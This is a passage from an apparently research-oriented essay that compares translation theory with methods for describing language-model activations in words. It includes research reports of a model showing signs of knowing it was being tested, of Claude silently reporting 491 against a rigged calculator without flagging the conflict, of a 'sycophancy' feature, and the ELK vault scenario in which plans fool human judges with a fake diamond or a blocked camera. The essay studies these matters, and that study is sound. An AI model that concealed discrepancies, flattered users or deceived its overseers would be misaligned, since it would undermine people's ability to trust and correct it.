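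All four improved after the lessons, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 5 of 12, from 4 to 7 of 12, from 3 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample was tiny and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves. Comparing the concept lessons with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to rule this out. The researchers made that comparison when the student was a program, and the concept lessons worked better. Finally, a puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, even if they chose it for a different reason.

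One of the puzzles shows how hard it is to put these concepts into words. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would have lost the game without that weakness. Each of these ideas has a name in chess, but the way they combine is new. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. They add that any description in natural language will resemble existing concepts, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

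The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles before and 2 of 4 after. If the improvement was more than luck, the grandmaster learned the concept without translating it, as Kuhn's historian learns to use Ptolemy's terms without finding modern equivalents.

### What a new word costs

Ayonrinde wants to make such teaching a regular part of interpretability, under the name Concept Enrichment, and offers two proposals for using the model's representations to teach the human interpreter new and useful concepts. Going by their names, Pre-Explanation Learning would teach the concepts before giving an explanation that relies on them, while Mechanistic Socratic Explanation would teach them through questions and answers. The chess study resembles Pre-Explanation Learning, except that no explanation followed.

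A new word is of little use without this kind of teaching, because it is exact only for readers who have learned to use it. Most of the Vietnamese airmen Sinaiko and Brislin interviewed disliked even the best translation of their helicopter manual, although they worked well with it. They complained mainly that it used unfamiliar Vietnamese terms for technical English words, and they would have preferred the English manual they had trained on.

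Staff in the bank's complaints department would have the same trouble with a report containing the label "pretext_M (faint)". The subscript would correctly indicate that the model's category may not match their own, but they would have to study many examples to learn where the two differ. Until then, they would probably read the label as "pretext".

Learning such words also takes time. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles to study three or four concepts, and at the end they still missed, on average, more than half of AlphaZero's moves. By comparison, the network that researchers used to trace the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

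## Should a rendering be faithful or easy to read?

A label such as "pretext_M" is accurate but takes effort to learn, while plain "pretext" is easy to read but may mislead. Translators of literature and philosophy have faced the same choice for centuries, and many still describe it in terms that date from 1813.

### Moving the reader or moving the author

In his 1813 Berlin lecture *On the Different Methods of Translating*, the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher held that a translator has only two options: to leave the author in place and move the reader towards him, or to leave the reader in place and move the author. For a Latin author translated into German, the first method produces German that still feels a little foreign, and the second produces the book he would have written if he had been German. Schleiermacher warned against mixing the two, because the result would be highly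 unreliable and author and reader would probably not meet at all.

He preferred the first method, especially for philosophy. He argued that the concepts of a language form an interdependent system, and that hardly any of them match a concept in another language. A translator who makes Plato talk like a modern German has to rebuild Plato's thought out of German concepts, and nothing limits "the wildest arbitrariness" in doing so. A translator who moves the reader bends German towards Greek, and tries not to translate one important Greek word with many different German ones.

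The American translation scholar Lawrence Venuti (1991), in *Genealogies of Translation Theory*, used this preference to attack modern publishing. He argued that fluent translation hides how much the translator has rewritten, and makes a foreign culture look familiar or even the same as the reader's own. His chapter *Invisibility* quotes reviews of novels in English translation from 1946 to 2005, which praise versions that are "crisp" or "seamlessly" done and complain about "clunky" ones. Few reviewers asked whether the translation was accurate. Penguin's 2001 advertisement for a new *Anna Karenina* left out the translators' names and quoted a reviewer's remark that it read so naturally that you forgot it was a translation.

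Venuti thought that foreign-sounding translations have the same problem. Schleiermacher's intended readers were a small educated elite, and the values of a reader's own language still determine what sounds foreign to them. So a translation can sound strange without being any closer to the original.

### The case for being understood

In 1680, the English poet John Dryden compared word-for-word translation to "dancing on ropes with fettered legs". The dancer may avoid falling but can't be expected to move gracefully. A more serious objection is that a translation nobody understands conveys nothing, however closely it follows the source. Nida's dynamic equivalence is based largely on this objection.

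Schleiermacher conceded that his method works only if readers already know and want foreign books, and if their language is flexible enough. Where the public isn't ready, he recommended starting with free imitations and paraphrases. He also left business dealings to interpreters, since the words there mostly refer to objects and facts that both sides can see.

Pym (1995), in *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*, objects to this either/or choice because it leaves out the translator, who stands between the two sides and can move in both directions. Most later theorists also describe translation in opposing pairs, but they accept a range of strategies between the two poles. The pairs are still useful for asking what a translator has given up, and developers of machine translation found a way to measure that.

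### Adequacy and fluency

In 1966, the American committee ALPAC assessed machine translations for "fidelity" and "intelligibility". By the 1990s, evaluators for DARPA, the American military's research agency, were scoring adequacy (how much of the meaning is there) and fluency (how well the text reads). The two scores were later found to be so closely correlated that judges at the main annual competition in 2017 rated only adequacy.

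In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) asked how each kind of error affects people who can't read the source. The 89 participants each read five machine-translated news passages and rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation. The fourth passage differed between groups. One group got another good translation, one got a clumsy translation that preserved meaning better than grammar, and one got a fluent translation with the wrong meaning.

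In Martindale and Carpuat's study, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy passage, but by only 0.21 after the misleading one, which was not significantly different from the control group. They had expected the misleading passage to reduce trust more, because readers would discover that it had fooled them. Trust in the misleading passage rose slightly after readers saw the human version, but the rise could be due to chance.

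This was a pilot study with one passage of each kind, and the readers had nothing at stake. Nobody checked whether they had understood the human translation, so some may never have noticed the error. Misleading passages were also rare at the time, making up about 1 per cent of the output in the 2016 competition, but they can still do harm. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

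The study also supports the case for fluency. After each passage, participants chose between two summaries with opposite meanings. Half of those who had understood every good passage chose the wrong summary of the clumsy one, which is no better than guessing. A reader who can't follow an accurate translation may come away with a false belief, just as a reader of a misleading translation may.

Readers of NLA descriptions are worse off than these participants because they never see a human version. If they don't have the source text either, the only errors they can notice are bad writing and contradictions.

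### Why accuracy and naturalness pull apart

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, argue that even an ideal translation system has to sacrifice one quality for the other. Their argument depends on how they define the two. Let *x* be a source text, *y*ʳ a human translation of it and *y*ᶜ the system's translation. If Δ measures how far the system's version departs from the meaning of the other two, then accuracy is

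*A* = −E[ Δ(*x*, *y*ʳ, *y*ᶜ) ],

where E is the average over many texts. Naturalness belongs to everything the system writes, taken together. Let *Q* be the distribution of all its translations, that is, how often it produces each possible text, and *R* the same for texts that people write in the target language. Then naturalness is

*N* = −*D*(*Q*, *R*),

where *D* is a distance that equals zero only if *Q* and *R* are identical. A system is perfectly natural if nobody can tell a pile of its translations from a pile of ordinary texts.

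Accuracy and naturalness are different aims, because a system that ignored its input and printed random German articles would be perfectly natural but useless as a translator. A perfectly accurate system is perfectly natural only if the distribution of its translations, *Q*\*, exactly equals *R*, the distribution of natural German text. Flamich and colleagues insist that *R* must not depend on the source language, since otherwise the standard for good German would differ between translators from English and translators from Japanese. *Q*\* does depend on the source language, so an exact match would be an extraordinary coincidence.

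The German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett* shows how faithfulness and ease of reading can conflict. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd. One such sentence does no harm, but a system that always wrote "female teacher" would use the phrase far more often than English speakers do.

They also prove that the best possible accuracy never rises as the required level of naturalness goes up. If *D* is convex, as such distances often are, each further gain in one quality requires giving up more of the other. The first result holds for any maximum under a tightening constraint, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that perfect accuracy and perfect naturalness don't coincide. That claim is easier to establish because the definition of naturalness is so demanding. Accurate German translations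 of British newspapers would mention cricket more often than German newspapers do, so a reader could tell the two sets apart even if every sentence were flawless German. A better choice of *R* reduces this problem, but the proof doesn't show how much accuracy anyone has to give up for good prose.

In human ratings from the 2024 competition, the weaker systems that scored higher on adequacy also scored higher on fluency. Among the best systems, higher adequacy went with lower fluency, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. Unbabel's system, which the company had tuned to an automatic measure of accuracy, came first on the automatic scores, but human judges preferred other systems whose output was more fluent. These results suggest that the trade-off matters mainly for systems that are close to the best possible. Flamich and colleagues recommend reporting separate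 scores for adequacy and fluency instead of a single score.

The argument doesn't apply directly to activations, because we have no body of ordinary English about activations to serve as *R* and no human translation to serve as *y*ʳ. The point about constraints does carry over, since a rule about style can't raise the best FVE that an NLA could reach and may lower it. But FVE measures how well the activation is reconstructed, not whether the description is true.

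### Convincing explanations and true ones

Translators often call a version faithful if it stays close to the original's wording. An activation has no wording, so this sense doesn't apply, and we have no more reason to believe an awkward rendering than a smooth one.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on reasons the model never used.

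They add that people can't measure faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't prove that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show what the system had relied on.

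Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than demanding perfection. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Fluency shouldn't count in a method's favour when judging its faithfulness, although the trust study suggests that readers will count it.

### What training does to an NLA's prose

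A further reason to ignore fluency in NLA descriptions is that it comes from the warm start and the style penalty, because the objective itself rewards only reconstruction. A well-written description therefore shows that these two measures worked, but is little evidence of how accurately the verbalizer described the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily during training. When they had a language model rewrite finished descriptions to make them coherent, the FVE fell substantially, whereas ordinary paraphrasing had hardly changed it. Some loss was to be expected, because the rewriting removed contradictory claims. The drop implies that the reconstructor was using the contradictions, or at least some of the claims involved.

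The description of the singer Jonn Hart's real name gave three incompatible names in a single sentence, and the judge model that Lek and colleagues used to assess writing counted this as a defect. But an attentive reader can also take the three names as a list of guesses and infer that the verbalizer had no firm answer. An editor who kept only "Kristopher Ellis" would improve the sentence but hide the uncertainty.

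Lek and colleagues counted such defects in clarity, coherence and economy, and combined the count with the rate of unsupported claims into one index. The index rose as training raised the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 for the three models they studied. These correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes worse writing, since two quantities that both grow over time will correlate anyway. But a translator who gives up style expects to gain accuracy, and here the prose and the truth of the claims both deteriorated as reconstruction improved.

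The deterioration may be partly avoidable. Flow-NLA reduced writing defects per description from 1.63 to 0.99 for Qwen, from 1.38 to 0.89 for Gemma and from 1.50 to 0.75 for Apertus, and the descriptions were about as useful. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed a logarithm from the verbalizer's reward formula, which slowed training but substantially improved the writing at the same FVE. Current NLAs thus look more like the weaker translation systems, which could still improve in both faithfulness and readability. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must eventually make descriptions less reliable and worse written.

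### "The model believes it is being tested"

The most familiar words researchers use for activations are words for mental states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write of cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was in a test. The descriptions behind such statements are often less personal, for example "this is a safety evaluation context". A language model graded whether each description showed awareness of a test, and two of the researchers, who graded 186 by hand, agreed with it 97 per cent of the time. This shows that the grader classifies the descriptions much as they do, but it can't show that an activation contains a belief.

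Some of the mental vocabulary, such as "thinking about", was already in the instructions for the warm-start examples. The verbalizer also sometimes writes in the first person, as when it describes a scenario "designed to manipulate me". The word "me" makes readers feel that they are hearing from the model under study, when they are reading a second model trained to describe it. Venuti complained about this kind of invisible translator, and the remedy is to write "the verbalizer's description mentions a constructed scenario".

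Researchers still have good reasons to speak of belief. The word is short, and it suggests predictions. People who believe they are being tested may behave better than usual, and they should be less inclined to believe it if the situation looks more realistic. Auditors can test these predictions on a model, and when they made prompts more realistic, the signs of awareness in NLA descriptions tended to decrease.

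Like the philosophical terms that worried Schleiermacher, "believe" belongs to a system of words, along with "want", "intend" and "doubt", and using it raises expectations about behavior. If a woman believes that a text is in French, we expect her to say so when asked and to continue it in French. When "French" was swapped into Claude's J-space, Claude called a Spanish text French but still continued it in Spanish. "Claude believed that the text was French" would be a fluent rendering of that state, but it would wrongly lead readers to expect Claude to continue the text in French.

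The word also makes a topic sound like a belief. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the grader flagged two as showing awareness of a test, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The phrase "safety evaluation context" could describe a state that represents tests as the topic of the conversation or one that represents the conversation itself as a test.

A more modest verb can help. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the position where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was "registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive". "Registering" is still a familiar word, but it commits them to much less than "planning", and the timing of the references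 supports the choice.

Replacing every mental word with a technical one would not be much better. Readers who see "evaluation-context component active" will probably think "it knows" anyway, and they can't tell from the phrase what to test. As a reasonable compromise, researchers can start by reporting what they have found, such as "the model's state carries information that this may be a test". They can move to "believes" as they find that the model uses this information in more of the ways a believer would.

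### Who needs which version

Researchers looking for hypotheses should read the raw descriptions, including the contradictions. They meet Schleiermacher's conditions because they know this kind of text, want it, and can put up with bad prose. If they guess wrong, they waste an experiment. Polished prose matters even less for programs that search thousands of descriptions for a recurring theme.

Flamich and colleagues suggest that scientific and legal texts call for adequacy, while literature benefits from a natural flow. Schleiermacher held nearly the reverse, since he wanted literature to keep its strangeness and left business to interpreters. Flamich and colleagues' rule fits renderings of activations better, because these are reports, and nobody reads them for the author's style. But people who have to act on a rendering without testing it also need to understand it. A judge or a bank's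 complaints officer who misreads an accurate report is no better off than if the report were false, so they need plain language that makes fewer claims than the raw description.

For the customer who asked to move her mother's money, the bank's fraud team could write, "The model picked up weak signs of a possible pretext. We have not tested whether they affected its answer." A complaints officer can understand this without training, and it doesn't say that the model suspected her. The team should keep the raw description in the same case file, as a separate document labeled with the verbalizer's name, because the plain version leaves out details that nobody could recover from it. The officer can then also tell which words came from the verbalizer and which from the team.

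## Is there one correct rendering?

The fraud team's plain sentence and the verbalizer's raw description are very different, but both could be true, just as two good translations of a novel can differ on every page. It is harder to judge two renderings that contradict each other when both pass every test anyone can run. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that even translations between human languages can conflict in this way, and that neither is then the right one.

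### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine imagines a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned, a task he calls radical translation. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes whether people agree. She even has to guess which word means "yes". If people answer either "Evet" or "Yok", she can repeat their own remarks back to them, and the word they mostly reply with is probably "yes".

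After many trials, the linguist finds that local speakers say yes to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where English speakers would say yes to "Rabbit?" But anyone who sees a rabbit also sees an undetached part of a rabbit and a rabbit stage, a short slice of a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" applied to parts or stages, the speakers would give the same answers. In a passage reproduced in *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine adds that a linguist who settles on "rabbit" is assuming that the speaker "is enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

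The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer should be yes if "gavagai" means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But her translation of the local word for "same" is also a guess. The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* shows how a rival translation survives the test. One linguist translates the question as "Is this the same rabbit as that?", another as "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", and both expect the same answer.

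The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested testing translations on combinations of words. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", speakers should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot, because it has a white part even though it isn't a white rabbit. If they don't agree, a rival translator can still keep "rabbit part" by translating their word for "white" as "part of a white animal". Each repair like this makes the rival's dictionary more complicated, but the dictionary still fits what people say.

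Quine concluded that linguists could write translation manuals for a whole language that contradict each other but still fit everything its speakers are disposed to say. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarises his argument about single words, which is that taking a word to refer to rabbits, rabbit slices or rabbit parts makes no significant difference to which sentences count as true. Quine accepted that translations can diverge less when a sentence depends more directly on what people can see.

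### Missing evidence or missing fact

Quine thought there was no fact about whether "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" is the correct translation. In his view, the question is like asking for Hamlet's blood type, which has no answer because Shakespeare never gave him one. It differs from asking how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died, which has an answer even though nobody knows it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that translation is more like the question of Caesar's hair, where there is a fact even if the evidence can't settle it. Theories in physics also go beyond the data, he argued, but we don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine answered that meaning is a special case. In *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* (1987), he argues that we all learn language by observing what other people say and being corrected by them, so there is nothing in linguistic meaning beyond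 what observable behaviour reveals. On his view, if two translation manuals fit all possible behaviour, no further fact could make one right and the other wrong.

Some critics took this as proof that Quine's behaviourism is flawed. John Searle, for example, argued that speakers know they mean rabbits and not parts of rabbits, even if an observer can't establish this. Quine agreed that his thesis followed from behaviourism but thought linguists had to be behaviourists.

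Quine's argument that no fact makes one translation correct does not carry over well to activations. Networks don't learn to produce activations by having a community correct how they use them. Quine also would not have looked inside the speaker's head, even if it were feasible, because he wanted the usage that society teaches and not the speaker's "idiosyncratic neural routings". Researchers who render an activation want to know about the network's equivalent of those routings. So Quine gives us little reason to think that there is no fact about what an activation represents, but the facts about the network may still fail to settle it.

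### Charity, and its limits

Donald Davidson took up Quine's problem in 1973 under the name radical interpretation. His main tool was the principle of charity, by which interpreters prefer readings on which speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Without it, an interpreter could defend any translation by attributing enough mistakes to the speaker. Charity rules out "elephant" as a translation of "gavagai", because speakers would then be wrong every time they said it on seeing a rabbit. But it gives no reason to prefer "rabbit" to "rabbit part", since the two are true on the same occasions.

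Quine himself used a form of charity. His translator avoids attributing glaring falsehoods to people unless that would make their grammar too complicated for them to have learned. This preference for simplicity favours "rabbit". The speed at which children learn words also favours it, because it suggests that they consider only a few candidate meanings. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* describes a hypothetical child with no such limit. The child's view of a scene contains a million bits of information, and a new word could mean any function of them. To pick out one yes-or-no function, the child would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ bits, far more than examples could supply.

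The limit on real children gives the linguist good reason to bet on "rabbit", because she and the people she is studying were once children of the same species. A language model has a very different history, and researchers are trying to find out whether it "is enough like us".

Charity also carries a risk that matters more when interpreting a model than when translating a sentence about rabbits. Researchers most want to know where a model differs from human judgment, either because it has detected something they missed or because it is wrong. An interpreter who prefers readings that make the model right by human standards will tend to remove these differences.

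### Looking inside the head

Quine and Davidson restricted their interpreters to behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis lifted this restriction in 1974, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, desires and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers have nearly complete knowledge of what a network computes. If knowing more about the mechanism settles which interpretation is correct, it should do so most easily in a very small network.

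In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such a network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1, and 0 otherwise. People can describe several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether A is 1 and B is 0, then whether B is 1 and A is 0, and to output 1 if either is true.

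Méloux and colleagues first went from the network to an explanation. They tried every sub-network, or circuit, and found 85 that always gave the right answer on their own. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation. The same neuron can have two readings. For example, its activity might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0.3 as "yes", and "A and B" if we count only values above 0.7. Either reading is acceptable if the later neurons can be read in a way that fits it. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

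The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching the network for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. To test a group, they copied its activity from one run of the network into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

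These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in the network as two incompatible explanations. Many of the 45,702 explanations would translate into the same English sentence. But the two algorithms would translate into different sentences, and both passed a test that involved changing the network's internals.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started from algorithms. The median fell when the networks had to learn several logical operations at once, though only up to four. One possible reason is that a network with more to do has fewer spare neurons. A language model has to do many things, so it may have fewer competing explanations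 than its size suggests, but nobody can list all the explanations of such a large network to check.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise use any explanation that works. That may not be enough for someone who wants to know why a bank's model refused a customer, because two explanations that predict the same refusal may give different reasons for it.

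### When the map does the work

The explanations Méloux and colleagues tested were at least easy to locate, because each step belonged to particular neurons. In large models, information is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers need a map that transforms an activation before they can say which part holds which step. Most use linear maps, which here do little more than rotate the activation.

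*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task can be matched with any algorithm for that task, under a few fairly mild assumptions. One is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Roughly speaking, the map can therefore identify the input from the activation, look up what the algorithm would have computed at that step, and store the answer where the test reads it. Another is that each possible output can be reached from some activation at every layer, so after the test changes the stored answer, the map can convert it into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The paper describes this as an extreme form of overfitting.

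They also found that such maps are not hard to train. They used a family of public language models called Pythia and the kind of sentence that Munigety gave to GPT-2, in which Tom gives a book to Anna. The algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. To test a map, the researchers replaced the part of the activation that supposedly held this order with the same part from a sentence that had the opposite order, and checked whether the model now named the other person.

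With a sufficiently complex map, the test succeeded 100 per cent of the time on untrained models. These models have random weights and can't complete these sentences, so the ability must have come from the map. Linear maps came close to perfect scores only on the fully trained model.

When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, it failed. This is encouraging because a stricter test can expose a map that does the computation itself, which an ordinary test on new sentences with familiar names had not done. Limiting researchers to linear maps isn't a full solution either, since there is good evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be.

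The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder is a language model, which makes it a far more powerful map than any in these experiments. Nobody trains it to find a particular algorithm, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But when a verbalizer and a reconstructor score well together, part of that score may come from their own abilities, and Sutter and colleagues' results are a reason to test them on material unlike their training data.

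### A reading that makes the teacher right

Too much freedom in the map is also a problem for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the task of getting a model to report information it holds when people can't check the answer. Suppose researchers train a reporter, a second model that reads the first model's activations and answers questions about them in English. The researchers can only grade its answers against their own beliefs.

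Logicians have long known that it is easy to make a sentence true if you can choose what its words stand for. "Snow is white" is true if "snow" means coal and "white" means black. More generally, Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such an interpretation can be built from the parts of a particular network, but a network with billions of numbers contains many things the words could stand for.

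Suppose the bank's experts label 1,000 messages as fraudulent or honest, and thieves fool them in 50 cases. The model has a pattern of activity that tracks actual fraud, and a reporter that attached the word "fraud" to this pattern would agree with the experts 950 times. Another reporter could attach "fraud" to a patchwork of other patterns that happens to match all 1,000 labels, and training would favour it. Unlike a reporter that simulates what people believe, this one would read its answers off the model's activations, but it would use the word "fraud" for the wrong thing.

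The training in effect builds in an extreme form of charity, since it rewards any reading on which the model agrees with its teachers. People learning to translate between two human languages can also learn from sentence pairs matched by bilingual speakers, which limits how far their readings can go wrong. For activations, the nearest substitute would be to train the reporter on components whose role researchers have worked out by other means. Researchers could also follow a component from when it first appears in training, much as historians trace a name back to when it was first given. Either approach would help only as far as the researchers' own readings were right.

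### What two world models have to share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's problem and ask when translation is guaranteed to be possible. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between them with their own hidden variables, called latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ can be worked out from Bob's, whichever one he uses.

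Her latent has to meet two conditions. Mediation means that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine it. If H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, then

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one region from the detailed motions in the other.

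Wentworth and Lorell prove that a latent with both properties is a function of Bob's latent, provided that Bob's satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must contain whatever the two regions have in common, or it wouldn't explain their connection. Alice's latent can be read off either region, so it is something they have in common. No weaker condition would give her this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's has to be recoverable from each of them separately.

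The result also holds approximately. For example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing.

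This is the strongest reason to expect that people and models can share some concepts, but it has three limits. First, many parts of the world have no natural latent connecting them. Second, people and models must make the same predictions about the parts in question, which is doubtful wherever a model has more information than we do. Third, even if Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, that function may not be simple or easy to find, so the difficulty that Sutter and colleagues raised remains.

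The theorem also doesn't settle what "gavagai" means. A rabbit is present exactly when an undetached rabbit part is present, and exactly when a rabbit stage is present, so a variable that records one of these facts also records the others. Natural latents guarantee that the information matches, but this doesn't help choose between Quine's rival translations, because they all carry the same information about the scene.

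### Do networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that shared concepts are the normal outcome. They cite the human-interpretable structure that researchers find in networks, the success of merging parts of different networks, and work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. If so, a rendering that works for one model should be a good first guess for another. But these networks learn from overlapping collections of human text and images, which may partly explain their agreement.

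Networks with similar abilities can work in different ways. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia use different circuits to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, confirmed the difference with a method for comparing two networks without describing what either of them does.

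They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this, they create variants of both networks by altering only components that play no part in the task. They then check whether a variant of one network resembles another variant of the same network more closely than it resembles a variant of the other network. If both networks work in the same way, this should happen only about half the time. With *n* rounds of two comparisons each, and *s* comparisons in which the variant of the same network was closer, the score is

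1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

It is 1 if relatives and strangers are equally close, and 0 if relatives always win.

Sun and Toneva tried the method on networks they had designed, so they knew how each one worked. The networks checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with networks from counting programs. On the sentences with two names, the average was 0.73 within one family of language models and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two families, GPT-2 and Pythia.

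This challenges the idea that networks converge on a single way of doing things, but they may still represent many of the same things. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model matched one with 160 million parameters, so researchers could study the small model and apply what they find to the large one.

The method avoids Quine's problem because nobody has to choose between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" to decide that two networks match. But if someone then describes the small model's workings in words, any mistake in that description carries over to the large model. The method also depends on knowing which components are involved in the task, and Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network can have many circuits that perform the task.

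### Belief, goal or topic

People who disagree about a rendering often agree on its topic but disagree about what the model is doing with it. Chalmers gives the example of a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts does not show which. Even a complete sentence does not show whether the model treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, and Chalmers argues that interpretability should aim to identify them.

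Current labels often don't distinguish what a model does from what it represents. One feature in a Claude model is labeled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a habit of the model rather than something it represents. The same activity fits two different claims, that the model is flattering the user and that it is representing flattery.

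Chalmers proposes a long-term goal of "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of a model's attitudes, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess" and a probability for each judgement. He expects this to take decades. To avoid arguments about whether models have minds, he allows for attitudes in a weaker sense, in which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

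Most theories explain a mental state's content by what the state correlates with (information) or what it leads the system to do (use). Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave many questions open, and that philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches. On the most popular theories, content also depends on the system's surroundings. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if their brains are just like ours. If this is right, two identical networks in different surroundings might need different renderings, and studying their mechanisms alone would not reveal this. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" will usually work for both networks.

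The bank's model shows what a combination of evidence can and can't settle. Its refusal fits two explanations equally well: the model takes the customer for a thief and aims to protect her mother, or it registers only whose account it is and aims to follow a rule. One refusal can't distinguish these explanations, because different beliefs combined with different goals can lead to the same action. Removing the pretext component would help to tell them apart. No experiment of this kind would distinguish "pretext" from "undetached part of a pretext", and the choice between those two wouldn't affect anything the bank says or does.

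## Will a trained translator report what the model knows or what people would believe?

Rival readings matter a great deal when they agree wherever people can check them and disagree wherever people have been fooled. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault to show how such readings get in the way of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. It relies on a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far from a camera in the vault and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system goes through many plans, and people judge the predicted footage, which is all they have to go on when a plan is too complicated to follow. A plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a screen in front of the lens, can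 look just as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

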